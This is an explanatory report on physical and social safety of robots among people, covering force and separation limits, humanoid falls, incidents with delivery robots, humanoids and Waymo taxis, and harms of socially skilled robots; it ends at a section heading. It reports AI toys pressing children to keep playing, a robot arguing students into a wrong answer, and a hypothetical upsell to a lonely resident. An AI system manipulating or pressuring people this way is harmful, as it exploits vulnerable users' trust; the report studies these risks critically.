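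All this stopping slows the robot's work. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm moving objects for 15,000 seconds, using recordings of people's movements. With standard separation monitoring, the arm completed 41 laps of its task, about one every six minutes. With a controller that also used people's acceleration to predict how close they would get, it completed 994, about one every 15 seconds.

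The forecast accounts for only part of the gain, because the faster controller could also swerve, while the standard one had to stay on its path. The faster controller swerved a lot, and the researchers warn that such detours could confuse a worker or send the arm into nearby equipment. A second predictive controller cut the average deviation from the planned path by 63%. Still, the result suggests that a robot can get much more done with even a crude forecast of where people are heading.

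### Limiting the force

The second method, power and force limiting, allows contact as long as it isn't too hard. The limit depends on the part of the body, since a forearm can take more than a face. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how designers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the contact as a spring that has to absorb the energy of the impact, which gives:

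v_max = F_max / √(kμ), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

F_max is the largest force allowed, and k is the stiffness of the contact. The effective masses m_r and m_h are how much of the robot's and the person's mass takes part in the impact.

Suppose the limit is 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, and the person's effective mass is 40 kilograms. With a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, or a fifth of that with padding, the robot's top speed would be:

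| Robot's effective mass | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 0.10 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.16 m/s | 0.35 m/s |

The heavy, unpadded robot would take five minutes to travel a 30-metre corridor, while the light, padded one would take less than a minute and a half.

Pagliarani and colleagues measure the safety of a contact by its margin, 1 − F/F_max, where F is the actual force and F_max is the limit. With a limit of 100 newtons, a 60-newton bump has a margin of 0.4, and a 130-newton bump has a margin of −0.3 because it exceeds the limit. For a frail resident whose limit should be 50 newtons, the 60-newton bump has a margin of −0.2. Because the robot has to predict the force before it moves and may be wrong, they recommend that it act only if a pessimistic estimate of the margin is positive, and otherwise fall back on a safe action chosen in advance.

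The margin measures only the load on the body. A 30-newton push has a comfortable margin of 0.7 against the 100-newton limit, but it could still knock a resident's walking frame out from under her.

### Factory limits in a care home

Both methods are part of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the old one. The formulas for separation distance, which used to be in a separate technical specification, are now binding. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are unchanged and remain guidance, but companies that install robots to work in contact with people now have to measure the forces.

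The limits differ for a body part that can recoil and one that is trapped. This matters in a corridor, where a robot could pin someone against the wall.

The new edition also gives some official support to the idea that a robot can be too weak to do much damage. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it creates a class of robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms, a maximum force of 50 newtons and a top speed of 0.25 metres per second. The safety functions of these robots can meet a lower standard of reliability than those of stronger robots.

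But the standard doesn't cover the tray robot. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare, household products, service robots that the public can reach, and any place open to the public or to adults who don't work there. The care home could use the standard's formulas, but it couldn't assume that limits meant for factory workers are gentle enough for an eighty-five-year-old.

ISO has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only a whole application can be designed and tested for collaboration. For example, a bump that is harmless when the tray robot is empty may scald someone when the robot is carrying soup.

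### When stopping means falling

Standard machine safety relies on a switch that removes power. A tray cart rolls to a halt when its power is cut, but a two-legged humanoid falls over because it has to keep its motors and balancing software running to stand still safely. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap.

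Walking slowly does little to reduce the energy of a fall, because most of that energy comes from the robot's height. An 80-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 metre per second has 40 joules of kinetic energy. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it releases about 550 joules more. Halving its walking speed would remove only 30 joules.

A humanoid also takes longer to stop. It can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it has to put its foot down first, and it may topple if it tries to stop too abruptly. Ding and colleagues at Siemens estimated a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds for a Unitree G1 humanoid, during which a person can walk nearly 1.8 metres. That is longer than the tray robot's whole separation distance, and it doesn't include the humanoid's own movement towards the person.

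They also cut the robot's wireless link 12 times, and each time it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell over in one of every six stops, on average, would still have an 11% chance of passing all 12 trials.

Sometimes a controlled fall is the safer choice. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a humanoid can still stop upright and switches to a fall policy if it can't. In simulation, the robot stopped from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions. These positions came from recordings of human movement unlike those in its training, so the 3.6% failure rate isn't the rate to expect in ordinary walking. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a related approach in which the robot tries to stay in states from which an emergency stop would work.

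Manufacturers have tried several other answers. Mint reported on some of them from a trade show in Chicago in 2026:

- Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a demolished building.
- Dexmate puts its robots on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low.
- Cobot also uses wheels, and limits its robots to walking pace and a modest grip.
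- Nvidia has announced a safety system that checks sensor data for hazards and can stop the robot, running alongside the system that does the robot's job.

Many robots also have emergency stop buttons, but on a humanoid the button has to trigger a controlled stop rather than just cut the power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit 5 avoids people, stops or drops to its knees, depending on the kind of human presence it detects. Kneeling reduces the distance the robot can fall, but it works only if the robot detects the person in time.

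For a care home without stairs, wheels look like the best of these answers, because a low, heavy base makes a fall unlikely. A robot that collapses in a controlled way could still land on someone's foot. Humanoid makers told reporters that they knew of no serious injuries, but that is weak evidence because so few of their robots work next to people. At one car-parts factory, for example, Agility's robots work inside a plexiglass cage.

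### Harm without a hard collision

A robot can keep within every force limit and still put people in danger. Suppose the tray robot stops in the middle of the corridor when it detects the resident. Her walking frame is too wide for the gap on either side, and the robot won't move while she is there. This is a two-party version of the freezing robot problem. She may try to turn round in a tight space or lift the frame over the robot, and either could make her fall. In a fire, the robot would block the corridor for as long as people kept arriving.

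Someone who thinks social skill is unnecessary can fairly reply that these problems are faults in the layout and don't necessarily call for social skill. The robot could always drive along one wall, leaving the resident 90 centimetres. The home could mark waiting bays and connect the robot to the fire alarm, so that it stays out of the corridors during an evacuation.

Simple measures can deal with other harms too. A robot that can only deliver trays to numbered rooms couldn't obey a visitor who told it to take away a resident's walking frame. A quiet bell would make it less likely to startle someone from behind. If residents ignore its warnings about a wet floor, a barrier would work better than a more persuasive robot.

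But people change their behaviour once they know a robot will stop. Researchers working with DGUV used virtual reality to study workers near a robot with a monitored zone around it. Cautious workers kept well clear, but others took shortcuts and accepted that they would sometimes trigger a stop. Care-home staff in a hurry could learn to step in front of the robot, which is safe only if the sensor detects them every time. DGUV also warns that frequent unwanted stops give people a reason to tamper with the system.

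The same guidance says that people may get underneath a monitored zone undetected if it starts more than 20 centimetres above the floor. In a factory the worry is that someone will crawl in, but in a care home a resident may be lying on the floor after a fall, and a robot whose monitored zone starts too high would drive into her.

Simple rules work best when the robot does one job in a building planned around it. They are much less useful when its job is to touch people. A robot that helps a resident out of her chair can't keep its distance, and to help her safely it has to understand how she is responding. A force limit caps how hard it pulls, but can't detect whether she is ready to stand or has gone stiff because her shoulder hurts. A fixed list of commands won't cover everything she might say halfway up.

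### Why a considerate robot still needs limits

Social skill can't replace physical limits, because predictions about people will sometimes be wrong. At 200 encounters a day, a robot that misread a resident in one of every thousand encounters would make 73 mistakes a year. A force limit would make any resulting contact less severe, though it wouldn't prevent the mistakes.

Engineers can also estimate how often a conventional safety system will fail. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop with an expected rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours, or one in roughly 15,000 years of continuous use. That rate covers equipment failures and excludes cases where a sensor was never able to detect a person. But nobody has a comparable figure for a humanoid's balancing software, let alone for a model's judgement of whether a resident is about to turn round. The models tested in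 TouchSafeBench often missed even contact that was already happening.

One solution is to let the less reliable system make the robot more cautious but never less. Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid its own obstacle detector, which could stop it, but left the detector out of their safety case because they hadn't established how reliable it was. A social model in the tray robot could likewise make the robot wait, slow down or choose another route, but it couldn't raise the speed limit or shorten the separation distance.

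The robot would, however, lose some of the usefulness that better predictions could give it. For example, it would never creep past the slow walker, no matter how high a probability the model assigned to her being slow. A less strict rule would let the robot relax its limits based on what a certified sensor can measure, such as her position and speed, but not on guesses about what she intends.

Social skill can also make physical limits work better. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that if a robot's planner keeps steering it towards danger, a safety system that acts only at the last moment may intervene abruptly or have no safe movement left. If the planner predicts that the resident will leave her room at lunchtime, the robot can wait in a bay before she reaches the corridor and won't have to brake hard in front of her.

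## What has happened where robots already work among the public?

Most problems caused by robots working among the public have been blocked paths, property damage or minor injuries, and reports of serious injury are rare. Driverless taxis have the best-documented failures, because US federal agencies investigate them. In several cases the car misjudged what the people around it wanted or were about to do. The evidence on delivery robots and humanoids comes largely from videos, complaints and company statements, which can't show how often things go wrong.

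A failure is social if a robot misreads people or breaks a norm, or if people misread the robot. It is perceptual if the robot doesn't detect something that is there, and mechanical if its body or motion control does something nobody intended. Companies often haven't announced a cause, so many of these labels are provisional.

### Delivery robots and broken glass

In March 2026, two delivery robots each smashed a Chicago bus shelter within a week. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security footage of the first crash, in which a Serve Robotics robot rolls straight into a glass side panel on a Sunday morning. A Coco Robotics robot hit the other shelter on the Tuesday. Both companies said they were investigating. Anyone sitting in the shelter could have been cut. The robots probably failed to detect the clear glass, which is hard for cameras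 and laser scanners to pick up, so better social skills wouldn't have prevented the crashes.

Coco replied that none of its robots had hit a structure like this before in more than a million miles of deliveries, and that they travel at only about 5 miles per hour. Most of those miles must come from other cities, since Coco and Serve together logged nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago's pavements in 2025. At one crash per million miles, 30,000 miles a year would lead to a broken shelter about once in 33 years. The robots may have driven much more in 2026, Serve's may be worse at detecting glass than Coco's, and rare events sometimes cluster, but the average over a million miles still looks like a poor guide to the risk beside a Chicago bus stop.

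The figure also covers only collisions with structures. In autumn 2025, a 33-year-old man trying to catch a bus tripped over a Serve robot and said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot. A Serve representative said he had walked away with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim for him. The failure was probably social, since either the robot didn't predict where a man chasing a bus would run or he didn't notice a low machine in his path. The two accounts show how a company could record an accident as harmless because the person got up and left.

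### Who steps aside?

People complain more often about delivery robots taking up pavement space than about collisions. MyJoyOnline quotes a Chicago resident who liked the robots until his family had to dodge one on "the one strip reserved for walking". He says people frequently step into the street to avoid the robots, and mentions reports of a person struck by a robot's safety flag and of robots blocking emergency vehicles at crossings. In Glendale, California, councillor Ardy Kassakhian saw a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person on one of the city's fairly narrow pavements.

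The stand-off is the clearest social failure in the delivery robots' record. As far as anyone has reported, the robot didn't touch the older pedestrian, so it succeeded by the standards of collision avoidance. But it left the pedestrian to work out how to get past, much as the robots in Goyal and colleagues' hallway left people to do most of the avoiding.

The burden is heavier for a wheelchair user. Suppose a robot breaks down on a narrow pavement, 50 metres from the nearest dropped kerb. Someone on foot can step into the road and back in a few seconds, but a wheelchair user has to go back 50 metres and then travel along the road in traffic until there is another way up. Kassakhian has also seen broken-down robots causing obstructions, and he wants Glendale's rules to include accessibility standards. Coco points to a benefit for some disabled pedestrians. It supplies live information about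 pavement hazards to BlindSquare, a navigation app for people who are blind or have low vision, according to La Nación's *Delivery Robots Accused Of Scanning Customers' Faces, Sharing Biometric Data*.

A group of robots can block a pavement even if each one behaves acceptably alone. In September 2026 a Chicago runner filmed several Coco robots crowded together on her route. Coco told ABC7 Chicago that a deployment error had made the robots reroute at the same time as they left their station, and that its team cleared them within minutes (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). The routing error led the robots to break an obvious norm about leaving room for other people. Tests of social navigation that send one robot past one person would not reveal this problem.

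Several cities have restricted the robots or may do so:

- Toronto has banned them from pavements since 2021.
- San Francisco allows them only in less busy parts of the city.
- Chicago has banned them from two small areas, and its pilot programme ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.
- Glendale is considering a temporary ban. Kassakhian says nobody asked the city for permission to use its pavements.

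Public opinion has influenced the debate as much as injuries have. Daniel La Spata, a member of Chicago's city council, said a survey of his constituents found overwhelming opposition to expanding the robots there, though neither shelter crash happened in his ward. A petition to pause the Chicago programme had more than 4,600 signatures by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. However, the builder whose camera filmed the first shelter crash said the robots didn't really bother him. Survey respondents and petition signers are self-selected, and their answers show whether they want the robots, not how dangerous the robots are.

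Starship Technologies, which supplies delivery robots in Britain, told reporters that its machines are "friendly" and "polite" and that perceptions need to change. Politeness is hard to assess from a robot's logs alone, because a robot that stops for everyone may look polite in them while people queue to get round it.

### Humanoids at shows and in shops

In mid-2026, humanoid makers told Mint that they knew of nobody whom one of these robots had killed or seriously hurt. By then humanoids had already hit children. The main events come from Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) and Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*:

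| Where | What the robot did | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Festival in Shanxi, China, March 2026 | Swung its arm during a dance and injured a child | Perceptual |
| Restaurant in California, 2026 | Danced out of control until people removed it | Mechanical |
| Amusement park in Xinjiang, China, reported in June 2026 | Kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial arts show | Perceptual |
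| Demonstration in China, September 2026 | Kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands | Unknown |
| Electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, 2026 | Kicked and flailed at a customer who had pushed it | Probably mechanical |

The boy in Xinjiang had leaned in close to a Unitree G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid, while it performed a programmed spinning kick. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons and mentions experts' warnings that this could damage a small child's internal organs. The robot apparently moved as programmed and would have done so whether or not anyone was nearby. It needed to detect that someone was within reach, which is much simpler than understanding children. A rope around the stage could also have prevented the accident.

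The September kick may have had a similar cause. The engineer dodged one kick, but another sent the controller flying. After he retrieved it, the robot finished its demonstration with a martial arts bow. That would fit a routine that didn't account for where he was standing, but the developers haven't announced a cause.

In the Saratov case, the customer shook hands with a shop assistant and then offered his hand to the robot, which didn't raise its own. He pushed its shoulder. A few seconds later it moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees restrained it. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* offers a mechanical explanation for what some viewers called revenge: a humanoid knocked off balance steps and swings its arms to recover, and a sensor error could send it in the wrong direction. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*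 adds that the movements could have come from the robot's programming or from someone controlling it remotely.

Even if the flailing was mechanical, it followed a social misunderstanding. The robot had hands and stood where an assistant might stand, so the customer reasonably expected it to know what a handshake was. Malle and colleagues warned about this kind of expectation. A box-shaped machine would probably not have been offered a handshake or been shoved.

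None of these accidents reportedly caused a serious injury, which is consistent with the makers' statement. But the G1 is light, and Mint reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). At the same speed, such a robot would have more than two and a half times the G1's kinetic energy.

### A taxi that tried to get out of the bus's way

Driverless taxis constantly have to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do, even though they look nothing like social robots. One of their failures is an unusually clear case of a machine misreading someone's intentions.

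In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

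The cars had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. It had caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of its way. The cars were applying a real norm about making way for buses in a situation where a more important norm required them to stay stopped.

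This failure was social because the cars had detected the bus and responded to it. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles and reported 12 related traffic citations but no collisions. It said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is some protection, but The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that one car in Austin, Texas, stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

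Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was in place. Opening an inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

The majority of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly twelve months passed between the fix and the new inquiry. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 per cent would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 2.5. Leaving out ten weeks of summer holidays would make the later rate about 3. The real counts could support a much worse conclusion,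 but NHTSA marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

### A child between two cars

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and ran across the road between that car and the large one in front of it. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

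In a statement quoted by KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026), Waymo says the taxi detected the child as soon as she emerged and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the same car with a human driver would have hit her with more than five times the kinetic energy. The Robot Report notes that the claim is difficult to verify because Waymo hadn't released a video.

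On this account the taxi's perception and reflexes worked well. NHTSA is asking the more social question of whether the taxi drove cautiously enough for its surroundings. The agency describes a school drop-off with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and a careful local driver might have expected a child to appear there before seeing one.

A rough calculation suggests that driving about 1 mph slower might have prevented the crash. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed. If braking cut the taxi's speed from 17 to 6 mph before contact, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at up to √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. The crash happened about 40 feet after the taxi left a stretch with a 15 mph limit. The calculation ignores changes in timing and relies on Waymo's own figure for the speed at impact,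 so it can't show that the taxi was at fault. But it shows why predicting a child who isn't yet visible could help more than braking quickly once she is.

### Flares, sirens and hand signals

In July 2026 NHTSA told developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The head of the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" (Carrier Management, 2026), meaning that these failures could happen without anything being broken.

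A car that misses a flare has mainly failed at perception, but one that sees an ambulance and stays in its way has failed socially. When fire engines block the road, a human driver will usually look for someone in uniform and follow their directions, even if that means mounting the kerb. Officials in Austin and San Francisco told regulators that the cars' behaviour had improved and then got worse again, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. If they are right, then as with the school buses, a skill that worked in one software version may not work in the next.

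Other recalls show that these cars lack more than social skill, because the faults had little to do with people's intentions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Another recall that year covered cars that could drive into closed motorway construction zones.

The social failures also don't show that driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's figure of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo calculated the figure itself, and it wouldn't include harm from a taxi delaying an ambulance. But driverless taxis never drive drunk or look at a phone, so they could plausibly injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, even if they respond badly to school buses.

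### The person behind the robot

Developers often have a person remotely help a robot with what it can't do alone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how this went wrong in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

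The taxi was right to be cautious, but the human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the taxi did, so copying the surrounding traffic would have led to the same mistake. The investigation hasn't yet established why the assistant answered wrongly. Someone who looks at a remote picture for a few seconds may have less information than someone standing at the kerb, and the software had no effective way to challenge the assistant's answer.

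According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), driverless car companies refused to disclose how often remote operators step in, and their standards for operators' qualifications and connection delays varied. Remote help also depends on the network. Stanford CIS raises the possibility that if a power cut had taken down all wireless communications, Waymo's taxis would have been unable to receive any help.

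Home humanoids rely on people even more. Mondaq reports that 1X Technologies began selling its NEO humanoid in late 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month, and that NEO does roughly 60% to 70% of its work on its own. For the rest, an operator in California wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it and can see into the buyer's home. Around the same time, Figure AI, another manufacturer, put its padded Figure 03 into homes for early testing.

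Humanoids haven't been in homes long enough to show how safe they are. NEO's safety record, once it has one, will reflect the work of both the robot and its operators. If the operators take over the hardest 30% to 40% of the work, even a perfect record wouldn't show that the robot could safely help a frail person by itself. A lawyer writing on Mondaq thinks buyers need warnings that home robots may misinterpret commands or fail to tell a child from an adult reliably.

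A remote operator can supply social judgement that the robot lacks, such as noticing that an old man is embarrassed about needing help to stand. But delays limit how quickly the operator can correct the robot's movements. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to return, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 20 centimetres before any correction takes effect, even if the operator reacts instantly. The robot therefore needs its own way to stop when it touches someone.

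### Kicking, tipping and testing

People also attack robots. In *Attacks, tip-overs and traffic incidents reported involving food-delivery robots in U.S. cities*, Myers writes that Fox News recorded incidents of people kicking and tipping delivery robots in Philadelphia, Los Angeles and other US cities, and some of the incidents led to arrests. Vandals have damaged delivery robots in Sheffield, England. In Chicago, someone had to recover a Coco robot from a canal in July 2025, and that December people flipped three Serve robots named Cassius, Sandra and Valerie. Valerie was making a delivery at the time. Serve gives its robots names and headlights that resemble eyes, but these didn't prevent the attacks.

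Some of this is vandalism, and some may be closer to an experiment. People who have never encountered a robot may step in front of it or shove it to see what it will do. The Saratov customer could have been doing this. Such tests are predictable, so a humanoid that becomes dangerous when a stranger pushes it isn't ready to work in a shop.

Social skill can help only a little. A robot could recognise that someone is about to kick it and move away, but it can't argue with a person who resents having it on the pavement. Yielding to everyone might reduce resentment, but it would also make the robot easier to abuse. An overturned robot may also block the path of a wheelchair user who had no part in the attack.

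### What the incident record leaves out

Estimating risk from a list of accidents requires knowing how many encounters went well. For delivery robots, the closest available data come from Chicago, where "just a handful" of safety incidents were reported in 2025 over nearly 30,000 miles. If that means five incidents, and a robot passes one pedestrian every 100 metres, there were about 480,000 encounters, or one reported incident per 96,000. At that rate, a care home with 200 encounters a day would have one reported incident about every 16 months.

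Each step of that estimate is weak. Nobody counted the pedestrians, and some of the incidents were attacks on robots. People with walking frames are also far less common among Chicago's pedestrians than in a care-home corridor. The companies reported the incidents themselves, and their reports would probably leave out a person who stepped into traffic to avoid a robot. Austin's records similarly lack the number of trips, so nobody can tell whether the 230 issues with self-driving cars that the city has documented, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), are a lot.

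Videos distort the picture differently, because people share what is funny or frightening. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* covered the reaction to the cluster of Coco robots, even though the cluster lasted only minutes. If an older woman stops going to the shops because the robots make her nervous, there is no video to share. Infobae's collection of robot "attacks" includes a clip whose location and robot model nobody has established. It also includes an industrial machine at a Tesla factory that pinned an engineer after someone forgot to switch it off. That was one of the more serious injuries in the collection, and it involved neither a humanoid nor a member of the public.

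Companies usually hold the most useful evidence. A robot's logs could show whether it detected the person, what it predicted they would do and when it began to brake. Investigators need these details to tell a social failure from a perceptual one. Waymo was able to identify a faulty prediction about the bus in its recall report because its engineers had those records. Without them, an outsider would have seen only a taxi that stopped for a school bus and then drove on for no obvious reason.

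## Can social skill itself do harm, and to whom?

Social skill can do harm because reading moods, winning cooperation and seeming to care also help a robot influence people, mislead them and collect intimate information about them. The evidence is clearest for children, people with dementia and users of companion apps. It shows mostly false beliefs, unwanted pressure and distress rather than lasting injury, partly because researchers have rarely followed people for more than a few months.

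### One ability, several uses

Suppose the tray robot's software learns that a resident talks more and refuses less on Sunday evenings, after her family has gone home. The care home could use this to send someone to sit with her, or the robot's supplier could use it to offer her a paid "companion" upgrade when she is least likely to say no. Both uses rely on the same inference, so a test of how well the software reads people can't distinguish a considerate product from an exploitative one.

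The upgrade would be harm by design, because somebody intended the effect. Harm can also be a side effect, as when designers choose a soft voice to avoid startling people and a resident concludes that the robot is fond of her. Outsiders can also misuse a well-meant robot, for example by breaking into its records to learn which residents are confused. These harms need different remedies, because a ban on manipulative selling wouldn't fix a misleading voice, and an honest company can still protect its database badly.

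### Reading affection into a robotic seal

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met robots, many shaped like animals. People often read intentions and feelings into simple movements and sounds. In one study, a man called Max decided that Paro, a robotic seal, liked him because it cooed and looked at him. When it turned its head down, he said, "What? I thought you liked me?"

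Some of these beliefs made people feel obliged to care for the robot. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy, and someone else worried about being unable to breastfeed it. Other people took a robotic cat's meowing as a request and became upset when they couldn't meet it. The designers presumably added the meowing to make the cat more lifelike, and it distressed these people because they found it convincing.

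A person's belief that a robot is alive can come and go. One person told Paro "I love you" and also mentioned its batteries. Another saw a robotic cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing fast, intuitive judgement from slower reflection. Purring suggests that the cat is alive, and reflection usually corrects this impression, but dementia can weaken the correction. In their view, a person who knowingly plays along isn't being deceived, but there is a problem when she doesn't know that she is playing along. It is hard for other people to tell whether she knows. Most of the evidence comes from observations by carers and researchers, and much less comes from people with dementia themselves.

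Thirteen studies recorded how staff or researchers talked about the robot during sessions. In five, they strengthened the illusion by treating the robot as alive, with remarks such as "I think it likes you", and in eight they gave neutral or truthful explanations. None of the 26 studies reported explaining afterwards what the robot was.

Many of the studies also described people becoming calmer, happier or more talkative. But only nine measured these changes numerically, and those that found statistically significant improvements had nine participants or fewer. Comfort might justify some illusion, but nobody yet knows how much these robots comfort people or how often they distress them.

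### Children and robots that are wrong

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer first. When they did, participants went along with them about a third of the time. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with three small humanoid robots as the group.

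Adults made more mistakes when a group of people gave wrong answers, but not when robots did. Children aged seven to nine who took the test with the robots made more mistakes than those who took it alone, and 74% of their mistakes on the misleading questions matched the robots' answer. They did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots hadn't simply distracted them.

Only 22 children took the test with robots, and Vollmer and colleagues didn't compare the robots with a group of human children. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who brought in the robots. Even if they were, the result is no less relevant, because a robot in a school or care home usually has an adult's backing too.

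*Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) tested a robot that could argue, whereas Vollmer's robots only announced answers. Twenty-two secondary-school students worked on a geometry problem with Furhat, a robot with an expressive face. All of them produced evidence for the correct solution, but the robot defended a wrong one. Three students gave in immediately, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a classmate or a written argument would have persuaded as many. The robot argued in a neutral tone and showed no doubt. The researchers suggest that a robot should signal uncertainty when its information is less reliable.

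Children's own accounts of a robot's influence may be misleading. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played a movement game at school with the humanoid Nao. They later said they had copied its odd movements more than the video showed. The researchers suspect the children gave the answer they thought was right. Some children may therefore resist a robot but be reluctant to admit it.

### Toys that are hard to switch off

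AI toys put a chatbot inside a plush animal or a small robot. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave three such toys to eight children aged 6 to 11. The children asked the toys about their birthdays and favourite numbers, as they might ask a new classmate. One girl was disappointed that her toy had no phone number, because she wanted to be able to talk with it at any time.

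The children had to say "go to sleep" to end a conversation. One boy tried "go to bed", and the toy carried on. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". This may have been poor engineering rather than an attempt to hold his attention. But when children asked for music, the toys also sent them to the company's app, which two boys called "advertising".

Some AI toys press children to keep playing. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests AI toys each year. ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns* reports that the group's 2025 tests found toys that expressed sadness when a child tried to stop playing. Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* reports that the group still found "clingy" toys in 2026. In ConsumerAffairs' *Toy safety concerns are changing*, PIRG's R.J. Cross says that a toy's safeguards get worse the longer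 someone talks to the toy. A toy that persuades a child to stay is therefore also more likely to say something unsuitable.

*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that when Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested three toys, 27% of their responses weren't suitable for children. The testers were looking for faults, so the figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary child would hear. Some products have improved. *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that the maker of the teddy bear Kumma withdrew it after it held sexually explicit conversations with researchers, but soon put it back on sale. *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (ConsumerAffairs) reports that PIRG found Kumma and the robot Miko 3 improved in 2026, and that parents can now turn off Miko 3's chatbot.

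Younger children may be the most at risk. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes 14 children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy. Children hugged it, kissed it and said they loved it. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, called itself a happy little bot and suggested keeping the fun going. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may tell a toy about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and get no comfort from either.

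Gabbo had enough social skill to encourage the child to confide in it about being sad, but too little to answer well. A more skilled toy would have understood the child, giving the child more reason to confide in it again. Better social skill could therefore fix the bad reply but make it less likely that an adult hears about the sadness. A toy could reduce that risk by suggesting that the child tell a grown-up.

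### When a companion changes or disappears

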